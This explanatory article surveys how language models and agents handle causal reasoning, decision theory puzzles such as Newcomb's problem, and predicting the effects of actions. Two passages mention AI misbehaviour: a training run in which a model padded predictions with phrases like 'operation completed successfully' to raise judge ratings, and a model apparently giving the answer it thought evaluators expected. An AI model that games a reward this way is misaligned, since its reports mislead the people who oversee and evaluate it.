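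### Can a model learn causes by predicting text?

One argument is that the usual way of training language models can't teach them the difference between association and intervention. Next-token training adjusts a model to predict each piece of text from the text before it. If the training text includes the incident log without the severity column, the best prediction after "rolled back" is a 59% chance of recovery.

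Two hypothetical companies have identical logs. At one, engineers rolled back mostly severe incidents, and rolling back raises the chance of recovery by 12.5 percentage points. At the other, engineers decided by tossing a coin, and rolling back lowers the chance by 19 points. Training on either log produces the same model, so its answer about what a rollback would do must be wrong for at least one company. A larger model or a longer log would not help, because the two logs would still match. Bareinboim and colleagues proved this limit for causal models in general, and the example applies it to training text.

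Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, make the stronger claim that standard training fails when two causal structures have nearly the same description, even if the data distinguish them. They treat a model as scoring each possible answer with a weighted sum of that answer's features. If the features of two answers have a similarity of at least 1 − δ, their scores can differ by at most Bκ√(2δ), where B limits the size of the weights and κ the size of the features. With more variables, the descriptions overlap more, so δ and the largest possible difference in scores both shrink.

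This proof may not apply to large language models, because it assumes that training hardly changes a model's internal features. It also limits only how far apart the scores can be, so a model could still score the right answer slightly higher and choose it.

The main reply to the two-company argument is that training text describes interventions as well as passive observations. It includes reports of medical trials, software tests and everyday attempts to fix things, along with people's explanations of what worked. If engineers report that they chose at random which incidents to roll back, the recovery rate they give for rollbacks estimates P(recovery | do(rollback)). A model that predicts such reports well has learned something about interventions, even though its training only rewarded prediction. In the example, text that mentioned the coin toss would distinguish the second company from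 the first.

The reply applies only to effects that someone has tested and described, and no published trial covers rollbacks at this company. A model also has to favor experimental evidence over a conflicting correlation, and a study of small models suggests that this doesn't happen automatically.

### When observations and experiments disagree

*Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) trained models with about 26 million parameters on simulated worlds where a hidden confounder could make the correlation between two variables, X and Y, run opposite to the effect of X on Y. In the test worlds, X and Y were negatively correlated, but raising X increased Y. Each prompt contained a few records from a world, and the model had to predict what Y would be if someone set X to a given value.

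Xun first varied how much of the training consisted of questions about interventions, while the prompts showed only observations. When these questions made up 0%, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 100% of the training, the models' accuracy in predicting the direction of the effect was 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. More interventional training made the models predict larger effects, but usually in the wrong direction. The sweep was small, so differences between neighbouring shares mean little, but there is no sign of steady improvement. The prompts also gave the models little evidence, since observations alone can't determine the direction of the effect when there is a hidden confounder.

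The type of evidence in the prompt mattered much more. Xun trained three models only on questions about interventions, giving each model a different kind of record in its prompts, and tested all three on the same 50 worlds.

| Records in the prompt | Right direction | No clear effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and experiments on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
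| Experiments on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The model that saw both kinds of record had enough information to find the direction, but the observations interfered. Doubling the number of experiments in its prompts didn't help. With the observations removed, it got seven of nine worlds right without further training. It also did worse with more observations. In 37 worlds where Xun could compare different amounts, the model was right in 31 with one observation in the prompt, 22 with two and 17 with four.

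A model could have given the 41 correct answers by always predicting an increase, because raising X increased Y in every test world. When Xun tested the models on worlds from CLadder, they nearly always predicted an increase, even when the true effect was a decrease. Xun then retrained two models with effects in both directions. On worlds like those in training, the model trained only on experiments still recovered the direction of the effect and about three quarters of its size, while the model trained on both kinds of record found almost no effect. So the experimental records were informative, but both models kept their bias towards increases on the CLadder worlds.

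These models are thousands of times smaller than the ones people use as agents, and they read lists of numbers instead of ordinary text. At 930 million parameters, the model with mixed records still reversed the effect in 14 of 44 worlds, compared with 3 of 50 for the model with experiments only, but both mostly predicted weak effects. These results don't establish that a frontier model would make the same mistake. They do suggest a simple test for an agent that has both an old log and its own trial results in its context, which is to ask it again without the log and see whether its answer changes.

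### Letting agents run their own experiments

An agent can also avoid being misled by a log if it runs an experiment. Xun cites a 2023 result by Lampinen and colleagues that agents trained only on passive data can learn strategies for finding causes, provided they can intervene when tested. The website agent could toss a coin at each new incident to decide whether to roll back. Incidents with and without a rollback would then have the same share of severe cases on average, and comparing their raw rates would estimate the true effect of rolling back.

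Experiments like this are slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 72.5% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level, the agent would need about 220 incidents in each group, and it would withhold the better action in half of all incidents. If the log records severity, the agent can largely avoid both problems by adjusting for severity instead.

The agent must also choose useful experiments and interpret them correctly, and models have been poor at this. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 data from simulated systems of four to seven variables. Each model could run a few experiments, setting a variable to a chosen value and observing the others, and then had to say which variables directly affect which. For comparison, they ran a classical algorithm that infers what it can from correlations, then experiments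 on the variable with the most unresolved links. The table gives F1 scores for identifying the direct effects.

| Method | Observation only | With experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Classical algorithm | 13.6 | 42.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1 | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6 | 22.9 |

Random guessing scored 23.6. The algorithm scored low without experiments because it doesn't choose an arrow's direction until it has evidence. With experiments, its score tripled, while the models' scores didn't improve. About two thirds of the algorithm's arrows were right, compared with just over a third of the models'. Tools for calculating correlations and testing independence didn't help either, because the models ran more tests and fewer experiments.

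The models in this benchmark could not write code, so they could not run the algorithm themselves, as an agent with a command line could. Both models were also already behind the best available when the study came out. Still, the result shows that access to experiments is not enough. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a task where people and models had to work out what activates a detector. The models did not consistently benefit from choosing their own tests, and they did worse than the best human explorers when the rule required a combination of causes.

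*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on designing drones to survive missions. Each agent could try designs on 200 drones in up to ten batches, but saw the damage only on drones that returned. In one scenario, most survivors have broken antennas because a working antenna gives away the drone's position, so drones whose antennas break are more likely to return. An agent that sees only the survivors may wrongly conclude that it should strengthen the antenna. This is an example of selection bias, in which the outcome affects which cases the agent sees.

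Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 68.0% of its drones surviving on average. The best possible designs achieve 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario, and random designs achieve 52%. When the researchers removed the selection bias, average survival across models rose from 63.8% to 72.5%. In about a tenth of the sessions on the antenna scenarios, the agent tried a suitably weak antenna but submitted a stronger one. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in one session even though it had seen 70% survival with the weak antenna.

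Chance probably explains part of the shortfall. If an agent divides its drones evenly, each batch has 20, and the standard error of a survival rate near 70% is about 10 percentage points, so one batch isn't enough to reliably distinguish a good design from a mediocre one. The best possible designs also come from full knowledge of the simulator, which no experimenter had. The agents' explanations are stronger evidence of a reasoning problem, because 87% to 92% of sessions scored zero on each criterion for causal reasoning.

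Roy and Parbhoo propose taking the final decision away from the model. The model suggests several possible causal structures, and a separate program picks the question that would best distinguish them, such as "Does B change if someone sets A?" The model answers, the program updates the probability of each structure, and the process repeats. On Corr2Cause, this method raised GLM-5.1's F1 score from 34.2 to 93.2 and that of the much older LLaMA-7B from 26.8 to 72.6.

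The paper calls these questions interventions, but nobody sets A and observes B. The model answers from the same list of correlations as before. If that list fits both a chain from A through C to B and a structure where C causes both, the model can't determine whether setting A would change B. The method's proof of success assumes that the model answers such questions correctly more than half the time. The gains are better evidence that splitting the problem into small questions helps, as Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar had found. GLM-5.1's starting score is also surprisingly low next to the 66.3 that o3-mini achieved with a more detailed prompt. The paper's second test, with up to 24 variables, can't resolve this, because the correct answer to every question is "no" and a program that always answered "no" would get full marks.

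### Planning with confounders

Another approach is to represent confounders explicitly in the agent's planning. *Counterfactual Planning for Generalizable Agents' Actions* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats planning as a structural causal model in which the state of the environment influences both what the agent does and what happens next. One component infers which features of the state matter causally for the current task. Another compares a planned action with what would have happened otherwise and uses the difference to refine the plan. The paper reports that agents in an open-world environment generalized better to new situations and adapted better to unpredictable feedback.

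For the website agent, this would mean estimating an incident's severity before consulting the log, then comparing incidents of that severity with and without a rollback. That works if severity leaves a trace the agent can see, such as the number of failed requests. If engineers had judged severity from unrecorded phone calls, the agent couldn't infer it and would have to experiment or admit that it doesn't know.

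## Should a model treat its own action as evidence?

A model should treat its own action as evidence about a hidden fact only if the two are still linked when the model itself is choosing. Models trained on an expert's actions can learn a link that existed only because the expert knew something they don't. If such a model treats its own choices as if the expert had made them, it becomes confident about the hidden fact for no good reason. The link is real in other cases, such as when someone has predicted the model's action or a copy of the model faces the same choice. Philosophers disagree about what to do in those cases, so a model's answer may reflect a choice of theory rather than a mistake.

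### The prize-or-frog game

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call the unjustified confidence self-delusion and explain it with a game. A prize is placed in one of two boxes with equal probability, and a frog in the other. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

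The expert opens box 1 in half of the records and box 2 in the other half, and finds the prize every time. The model correctly learns that the expert always wins, so P(prize | box 1) and P(prize | box 2) are both 1.

Now the model has to open a box without being told where the prize is. The expert opened each box equally often, so the model picks one at random, say box 1. It has two ways to predict what it will find.

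- **Conditioning.** The model treats its pick as if the expert had made it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the prize is in box 1 is (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1. The model is now certain of the prize, and it would have been just as certain if it had picked box 2.
- **Intervening.** The model replaces the expert's rule with its own random pick, which has no connection to where the prize is. The probability that the prize is in box 1 stays at ½, so P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

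The location of the prize is a hidden confounder, like severity in the incident log, except that here the model misreads its own action. In the records, the location determined both which box the expert opened and what the expert found. If the model could see where the prize was, both methods would give the same answer, because its pick would add no information.

A different setup could have produced the same records, as with the two companies' identical logs. If a host always put the prize in whichever box the player had chosen, picking a box really would guarantee the prize.

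### How the error builds up

Over a longer task, a model can keep adding to its own false evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated a model imitating an expert who plays five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

At first, the model gives each machine a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its choice as an intervention, its probability that machine 3 is best falls to about 8%. If it conditions on its choice, the probability rises to 33%, because it treats the choice as if the expert had made it, and that apparent evidence outweighs the loss. In three sample runs of 20 rounds, the model that conditioned on its choices settled on a wrong machine twice, while the model that treated them as interventions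 found the best one every time.

Language models can make the same error because their own words become part of the text they read next. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it was, so the model may take its own guess as evidence and repeat it with more confidence. An agent that guesses that a disk is full could do the same. The danger is small if the agent then reads the disk's free space, because the guess has little influence once the agent has good direct evidence.

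### Can training remove it?

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. The model predicts what the expert would do and samples its own action from that prediction. After the environment responds to the action, the expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what the right action would have been, and training adjusts the model's prediction towards it. The model learns to rely on the results of its actions, because its actions alone give it no information about what the expert knows.

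This requires an expert who can respond to whatever the model does, not just records of the expert's past games. If the model opens box 1 in a game where the expert opened box 2, the record can't show how the game would have continued. A record in which the expert opened box 1 doesn't help either, because the prize was in box 1 in that game.

Douglas and colleagues show that a model can also improve without an expert by training on its own actions and their results. They tested this on a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, while the other five varied. The experts in the training data knew the whole code. A model trained on their games could learn only the ten fixed settings, but after guessing the other five, it predicted that the lock would open.

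The researchers measured the gap between the model's predicted chance of success and the true one. Training on the model's own games reduced this gap from 1.386 to 0.177. The model opened the lock about as often as before (17.1% of the time, up from 16.3%), so the training mainly improved its estimates of when it had failed. A model trained only on random play succeeded 0.05% of the time, so the expert games were still useful.

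The new training data must include what actually happened. In the padlock experiment, the researchers labelled unsuccessful games as failures. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's output is simply added to its training text, further training will confirm its delusions.

A model can make a similar mistake about its own future actions. In another game from Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a diamond only 1/3 of the time. It makes its first choice as if its next two would be random, even though after a diamond it would always choose two more and win.

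Repeatedly training the model on its own winning games fixes this. Its chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, and approaches 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that this retraining leads to the best policy in the limit, under simplified conditions including a finite game and a starting policy that tries every action. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised a small model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it went first, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½.

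Most language models used as agents have also been trained on the results of their own actions, so they should be less prone to self-delusion than models trained only to predict text. It is unclear how much less, because these experiments used tiny models and simple games.

### When an action really is evidence

One way to recognize self-delusion is to imagine a record of the agent's own past choices. In such a record of the prize-or-frog game, the model would have won half the time, whichever box it picked. Even someone who thinks agents should treat their actions as evidence would then put the chance of a prize at ½, so the model's certainty is a mistake on any theory.

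Newcomb's problem is different because the link would also appear in the agent's own record. The agent can take an opaque box alone, or both that box and a clear one containing $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts $1 million in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. In the version that MacDermott and colleagues use, the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

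Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by conditioning on it. The agent keeps its observations fixed but lets its beliefs about everything else change with the action. Causal decision theory evaluates an action as an intervention, so the agent also keeps fixed its beliefs about anything the action doesn't affect, such as what is already in the opaque box in Newcomb's problem.

| Theory | Expected value of one box | Expected value of both boxes |
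|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Causal | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |

With these prizes, evidential decision theory recommends taking only one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, while causal decision theory recommends taking both whatever q is.

The same disagreement arises in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. In a version from *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, both players get 1 point if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. An evidential reasoner facing an exact copy expects 1 point from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so it cooperates. A causal reasoner treats the copy's choice as fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability p, the causal reasoner expects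 2p − 1 points from cooperating and 2p from defecting, so it defects, which is better by one point for any p.

Functional decision theory is a third approach. As MacDermott and colleagues formulate it, the agent intervenes on its decision rule instead of on a single action. The same rule determines the copy's choice and affects the prediction, so the agent cooperates with its copy and takes only one box. It takes one box even when both are transparent and it can see the million. Evidential and causal reasoners would then take both, because their choice is no longer evidence about the contents.

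### The case for each side

The best argument for taking both boxes is that the contents can't change now. If the million is there, taking both boxes gives $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both gives $1,000 instead of nothing. A friend who could see inside the opaque box would recommend taking both either way.

The best argument for taking one box is that people who do so nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both almost never do. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, and that a rational person can't get that reward by giving up $1,000 after the prediction is made. But if an agent could choose its decision rule before the prediction, it would want one that takes one box, even by causal standards, because that choice would influence what goes in the box.

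Decision theories partly disagree about what counts as doing well. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) notes that many theorists hold strong views on Newcomb's problem without specifying a measure of performance. People who take one box win more on average, but whether the opaque box is filled or empty, each person would win $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one.

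*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) defends causal decision theory using a realistic predictor. Such a predictor could exceed 50.05% accuracy using ordinary statistical patterns, perhaps in people's ages or grades. Taking one box doesn't change anyone's age or grades, so Neal argues that people should take both. Taking one box, the evidential answer, looks much less attractive in this case than with a mysterious, almost perfect predictor.

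Neal thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the person's thoughts, so the person couldn't tell whether they were the real participant or the simulation. If they are the simulation, taking one box causes the real participant to receive the million. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely and the person cares only about the real participant's winnings. Taking one box then gains an expected $500,000 through the simulation and gives up an expected $500 in the real choice. Causal decision theory therefore recommends taking one box too.

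These cases are less far-fetched for AI systems than for people, because others can copy a model or run it in advance to see what it does. But two agents built on the same model may have different instructions and histories, so they won't necessarily make the same choice.

### What models choose

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of ability and attitude questions about Newcomb-like problems. The ability questions have correct answers, such as what causal decision theory recommends in a given situation, while the attitude questions ask what the model would do when causal and evidential decision theory disagree. Models that did better on the ability questions tended to favour evidential decision theory on the attitude questions.

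Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 repeats the test on recent Claude models and finds the same pattern. Both ability and agreement with evidential decision theory also rose when the models reasoned more before answering. This doesn't prove evidential decision theory is right, since more capable models may have absorbed different arguments from their training text.

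Evidential decision theory may be the wrong description of what Mythos 5 prefers. The question set scores only causal and evidential answers, but Mythos 5 often brought up functional decision theory. In 102 transcripts, it worked out what functional or closely related theories recommend. In 90 of these, it concluded that they recommend the evidential answer, and it chose that answer every time. In the other 12, it concluded that functional decision theory recommends the causal answer, and it chose that answer 10 times.

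In one of these problems, an agent faces blackmail over a possible scandal that would cost it $150 million. A perfect predictor sends a letter demanding $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. But paying doesn't prevent scandals. If the chance of a scandal is 1%, an agent that always pays loses $100.5 million on average, while one that always refuses loses $1.5 million. Mythos 5 refused, but it recognized the problem from a published paper and named the "expected answer". Its refusal may therefore reflect the answer it thought was expected more than what it would do as an agent.

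Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the stronger Mythos 5.1 lists no decision theory evaluation. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had other recent models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%, and sampled ten decisions at each level.

| Model | Choices as similarity rose |
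|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0%, always cooperated by 60–80% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defected |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but fell to 0% at higher levels |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both choices at every level |

In their written reasoning, the models mostly justified cooperation as best for themselves, and rarely as best for both players. Several are smaller models whose developers have stronger ones.

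### Mistakes and preferences

Some of these choices fit a decision theory. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it couldn't influence, which is causal reasoning. The six models that cooperated with similar players acted as evidential decision theory recommends. Oesterheld (2019) notes in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* that decision theorists disagree about which approach is right. Calling either pattern a mistake would require settling that disagreement.

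Claude Haiku 4.5's pattern is harder to defend. If 80% similarity is a reason to cooperate, 100% is a stronger one, and if similarity is irrelevant, the model should have defected throughout. Some models also cooperated less when the prompt described the score as a measure of difference instead of similarity. Under either theory, a change in wording shouldn't affect the choice when the evidence is the same.

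Kundu and colleagues also found that it hardly mattered which test the similarity score came from, and that Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. An evidential reasoner should care where the score came from, because two agents may answer science questions alike but choose differently in a prisoner's dilemma, and a random score is no evidence of what the other agent will choose.

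Models that share a decision theory can also choose differently because they make different unstated assumptions. Suppose an evidential reasoner takes 70% similarity to mean a 70% chance that the other player makes the same choice. With the payoffs above, if the other player does the opposite the other 30% of the time, cooperating is worth 0.4 points and defecting 0.6. If the other player instead defects that 30% of the time, cooperating is still worth 0.4 but defecting is worth 0. Kundu and colleagues saw models make both assumptions, though the second was more common.

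A model's wrong answer can also look like a preference for a different decision theory. In the Smoking Lesion problem, a hidden condition causes both cancer and an urge to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Smoking seems to be evidence of the condition, so evidential decision theory appears to recommend abstaining. According to the tickle defence, however, a person who has already noticed the urge learns nothing more from smoking. Emery Cooper, who helped write the 2024 question set, found that Claude Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of abstaining in a variant where both evidential and functional decision theory recommend the equivalent of smoking. The model may have misapplied a theory it otherwise favours. Cooper also set aside 16 of its answers because the questions measured something else, such as agreement with an argument for a theory.

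Training can change which decision theory a model prefers. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that reinforcement learning on this game moved Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, towards causal decision theory. The post describes a scoring method that gives each attempt the points it would earn on average against the others in its group. Within any mixed group, defecting earns at least one point more than cooperating, so training reinforces defection. A group's average score equals the share of its attempts that cooperate, so the average falls from 1 towards 0 as defection spreads.

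## How accurately do models predict what an action will change?

Recent models predict the effects of their actions well when they have the environment's complete rules, but poorly when some of its rules or contents are hidden. Given complete rules, the best models of early 2026 can write valid plans hundreds of steps long. In a business database with hidden automation, models from a few months earlier missed most of the changes their actions would cause.

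### Preconditions and effects

To predict the result of an action, a model has to judge whether the action can take effect in the current state (its executability) and then work out the next state. For a one-handed robot in a kitchen, the current state might be that a cup is standing on a plate, the plate is on the table and the tap is off. Each action has preconditions, which must hold for it to work, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

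| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the cup off the plate | hand empty, cup on plate | hand holds cup, plate clear | hand empty, cup on plate |
| Put the cup in the sink | hand holds cup | cup in sink, hand empty | hand holds cup |
| Pick up the plate | hand empty, plate clear, plate on table | hand holds plate | hand empty, plate on table |
| Turn on the tap | hand empty, tap off | tap on | tap off |

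If the state is a set of facts s, an action can take effect when s contains all of the action's preconditions. The next state is then (s − D) ∪ A, where D is the set of facts the action makes false and A is the set it makes true. All other facts stay the same.

The robot can't pick up the plate while the cup is on it. Once it lifts the cup, its only hand is full, so it has to put the cup in the sink before it can pick up the plate. A plan that leaves out this step sounds sensible but can't work.

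If the robot then turns on the tap, the cup fills with water. The table doesn't list this effect, because the environment makes the change by itself once the tap is on.

### An early test with GPT-4

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example of a cup in a sink to distinguish the changes an action makes directly from those the environment makes by itself. The study tested GPT-4 on 31 text games about everyday and scientific tasks, such as mixing paint. The model received the full current state, the action and usually the rules of the game, and had to predict the next state.

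When something changed, GPT-4 correctly predicted an action's direct effects at most 77.1% of the time and the environment's own changes at most 49.7% of the time. It got both right at most 59.9% of the time. Without the rules, its best score on the environment's changes fell to 24.4%.

GPT-4 predicted most simple yes-or-no facts well. It made more mistakes with facts that required arithmetic, such as temperature, and with those that required common sense or scientific knowledge. It also left out some of the environment's changes when it had to predict everything at once, even though it got them right when asked only about those changes.

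Four of the researchers tried a sample of the same problems and scored 80%, compared with about 50% for GPT-4. The sample came from the five games where GPT-4 did worst, so it exaggerates the gap. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

### Plans that ignore preconditions

A plan fails if even one of its actions can't take effect. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) found that such actions were the main reason for failure in four older models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The models read 50 tasks in ordinary language, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and finding beds for hospital patients. A program checked every action against a hidden list of preconditions and effects.

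Ten of the tasks were impossible. Of the other 40, 35 could be solved in 2 to 30 actions, and five delivery tasks needed 39 to 63. In one version of the test, the model wrote a complete plan in advance. In the other, it acted one step at a time and could check the current state at any time, but an action that couldn't take effect ended the attempt.

The table shows average results for some of the methods across the four models. In Tree of Thoughts, the model proposes several ways to continue a plan, scores them and keeps the best. The critic is a second call to the same model to review each action before the agent takes it.

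| Method | Solvable tasks solved | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Plan in advance, direct answer | 35.0% | 1,500 |
| Plan in advance, reasoning first | 47.5% | 4,300 |
| Plan in advance, Tree of Thoughts | 27.5% | 32,300 |
| Step by step, ReAct | 23.1% | 25,600 |
| Step by step, ReAct with a critic | 19.4% | 45,100 |

Depending on the prompting method, between 46% and 64% of the plans written in advance included an action that couldn't take effect. These plans made up 89% of the failures. Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct answer, and the agents with a critic used about 30 times as many, but both solved fewer tasks on average. The critic couldn't observe the state directly, so it could easily make the same mistake about it as the agent.

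GPT-4o solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks when it reasoned first, the best result in the test. The benefit may be partly luck, because there were only 40 solvable tasks and none of the differences between methods remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Every model did worse when acting step by step than when planning in advance, and the best step-by-step result was 40%. Acting step by step should have been at least as easy, since an agent could write a whole plan first and then carry it out. The agents checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions, even though their instructions advised them to check when unsure. The lack of checking can't fully explain the gap, because models that planned in advance couldn't check at all. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues suggest that the agents committed to individual actions before they had a complete plan.

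The researchers deliberately left out reasoning models, which do much better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new planning tasks, with all preconditions and effects written in a formal language, and used a program to check every plan. They also replaced all the meaningful names with random strings, so that words like "drive" or "truck" could not serve as clues.

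| Solver | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

The models wrote several valid plans with more than 200 steps, so they can avoid precondition errors over long sequences, at least where the plan repeats a simple pattern. GPT-5 solved fewer tasks when the names were random, which shows that it partly relied on what the words meant. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized a familiar puzzle despite the random names, but only in four of the eight types of task. On the other four, it solved just seven fewer tasks than with normal names.

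### Training models to predict responses

Agents rarely get a complete list of an environment's rules, but models can learn how it behaves from records of past actions and their results. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on such records. Most came from GPT-4o acting in a household game (ALFWorld), a science game (SciWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and a shopping site (WebShop). Records of responses from software tools came from a public dataset.

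The models were trained to predict each response from the actions and responses before it. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly, including whether the task was complete. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Model | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | Software tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1 | 13.1 | 9.2 | 46.1 | 0.0 |
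| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 65.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7 | 56.8 | 17.7 | 58.8 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 56.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 | 48.9 |

Some of the improvement comes from learning the environment's exact wording. Three examples nearly quadrupled GPT-5's score on SciWorld, probably by teaching it more about how the game phrases its responses than about science. In TextWorld, a model could predict the right state and still get no credit because it used different wording.

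The three games follow fixed rules, and accuracy on them levelled off after about 20,000 records. The shopping site and the software tools needed more data and larger models, partly because their responses depend on facts that the records don't contain, such as the catalogue behind a page of search results. When GPT-4o chose actions in a simulated version of WebShop, those actions succeeded in the real WebShop only 56% as often as actions it chose there directly. Starting the simulation with real search results raised that ratio to nearly 100%.

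Imperfect predictions can still help before an agent takes a step it can't undo. Checking out in WebShop ends the task, so Li and colleagues had agents use the trained model to predict whether a purchase would succeed before making it. With up to two checks, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose only from 61% to 62%. With up to 50 checks, GPT-4 Turbo's rate was lower, at 25.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was still 62%.

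The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes similar training on a much larger scale, with more than 10 million records from seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web searches and Android phones. The training had three stages:

1. The model learned to predict the environments' responses and also read specialist text on subjects such as law and medicine. Training gave little weight to responses that only repeated the action.
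2. The model learned from about 7,000 examples to reason in writing before making a prediction.
3. Reinforcement learning rewarded predictions that a judge model rated highly when it compared them with the real response. For some examples, a program also checked the prediction.

In the third stage, the model learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, which raised its ratings without making them more accurate. In response, the team made the program's checks part of the reward and gave the judge stricter instructions.

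The study tested predictions on 2,170 steps from real agent runs. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the real response and rated its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. These ratings were converted to a score out of 100, which is not a percentage of correct predictions. Training raised the larger model's score from 54.7 to 58.7 and the smaller model's from 47.7 to 56.4. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 without this training, only 0.4 points below the larger model. Factual accuracy was the lowest of the five ratings, and no model scored above 38 on web searches.

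### A prediction that changed the plan

One case shows how a better prediction can lead an agent to a better action. The smaller Qwen model had to set up a mail server to deliver messages for a mailing list's address to the mailing-list software. It had told the server where to send them, but the server still rejected the address as an unknown user.

Before the reinforcement learning on predictions, the model predicted that the server would choose a route before checking the recipient, so it kept changing the routing settings until it ran out of time. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server would reject an unknown recipient before checking the routing settings. It added the mailing list's addresses to the table of known recipients, and the setup passed all its tests.

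After training, the share of the model's explicit predictions that were correct rose from 69.9% to 78.3% on a set of command-line tasks, and its task success rate rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. The model was trained only to predict responses, without using any tools, so the skill seems to have carried over to acting. But the training could also have improved the model's general reasoning, and the mail server is a single case that the team selected. The accuracy figures also exclude every step where the model didn't write down a prediction.

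### Errors that remain

Newer models are not automatically good at predicting how a particular environment will behave. When Long and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on part of the Qwen Team's benchmark, it scored 55.8 on command lines and 65.9 on software engineering, compared with 53.7 and 66.3 for GPT-5.4. Its scores rose to 65.4 and 70.6 when it could consult records of past interactions and kept a separate account of the current state. In a further test on command lines, examples of real responses helped more than general rules a model had derived from them.

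A model's general knowledge can even mislead it. In ALFWorld, a model simulating the game without such records accepted the command "put" and reported that a tissue box had moved. In the real game the box didn't move, because the correct command is "move" and "put" doesn't exist. Nobody could infer that from knowing how households work.

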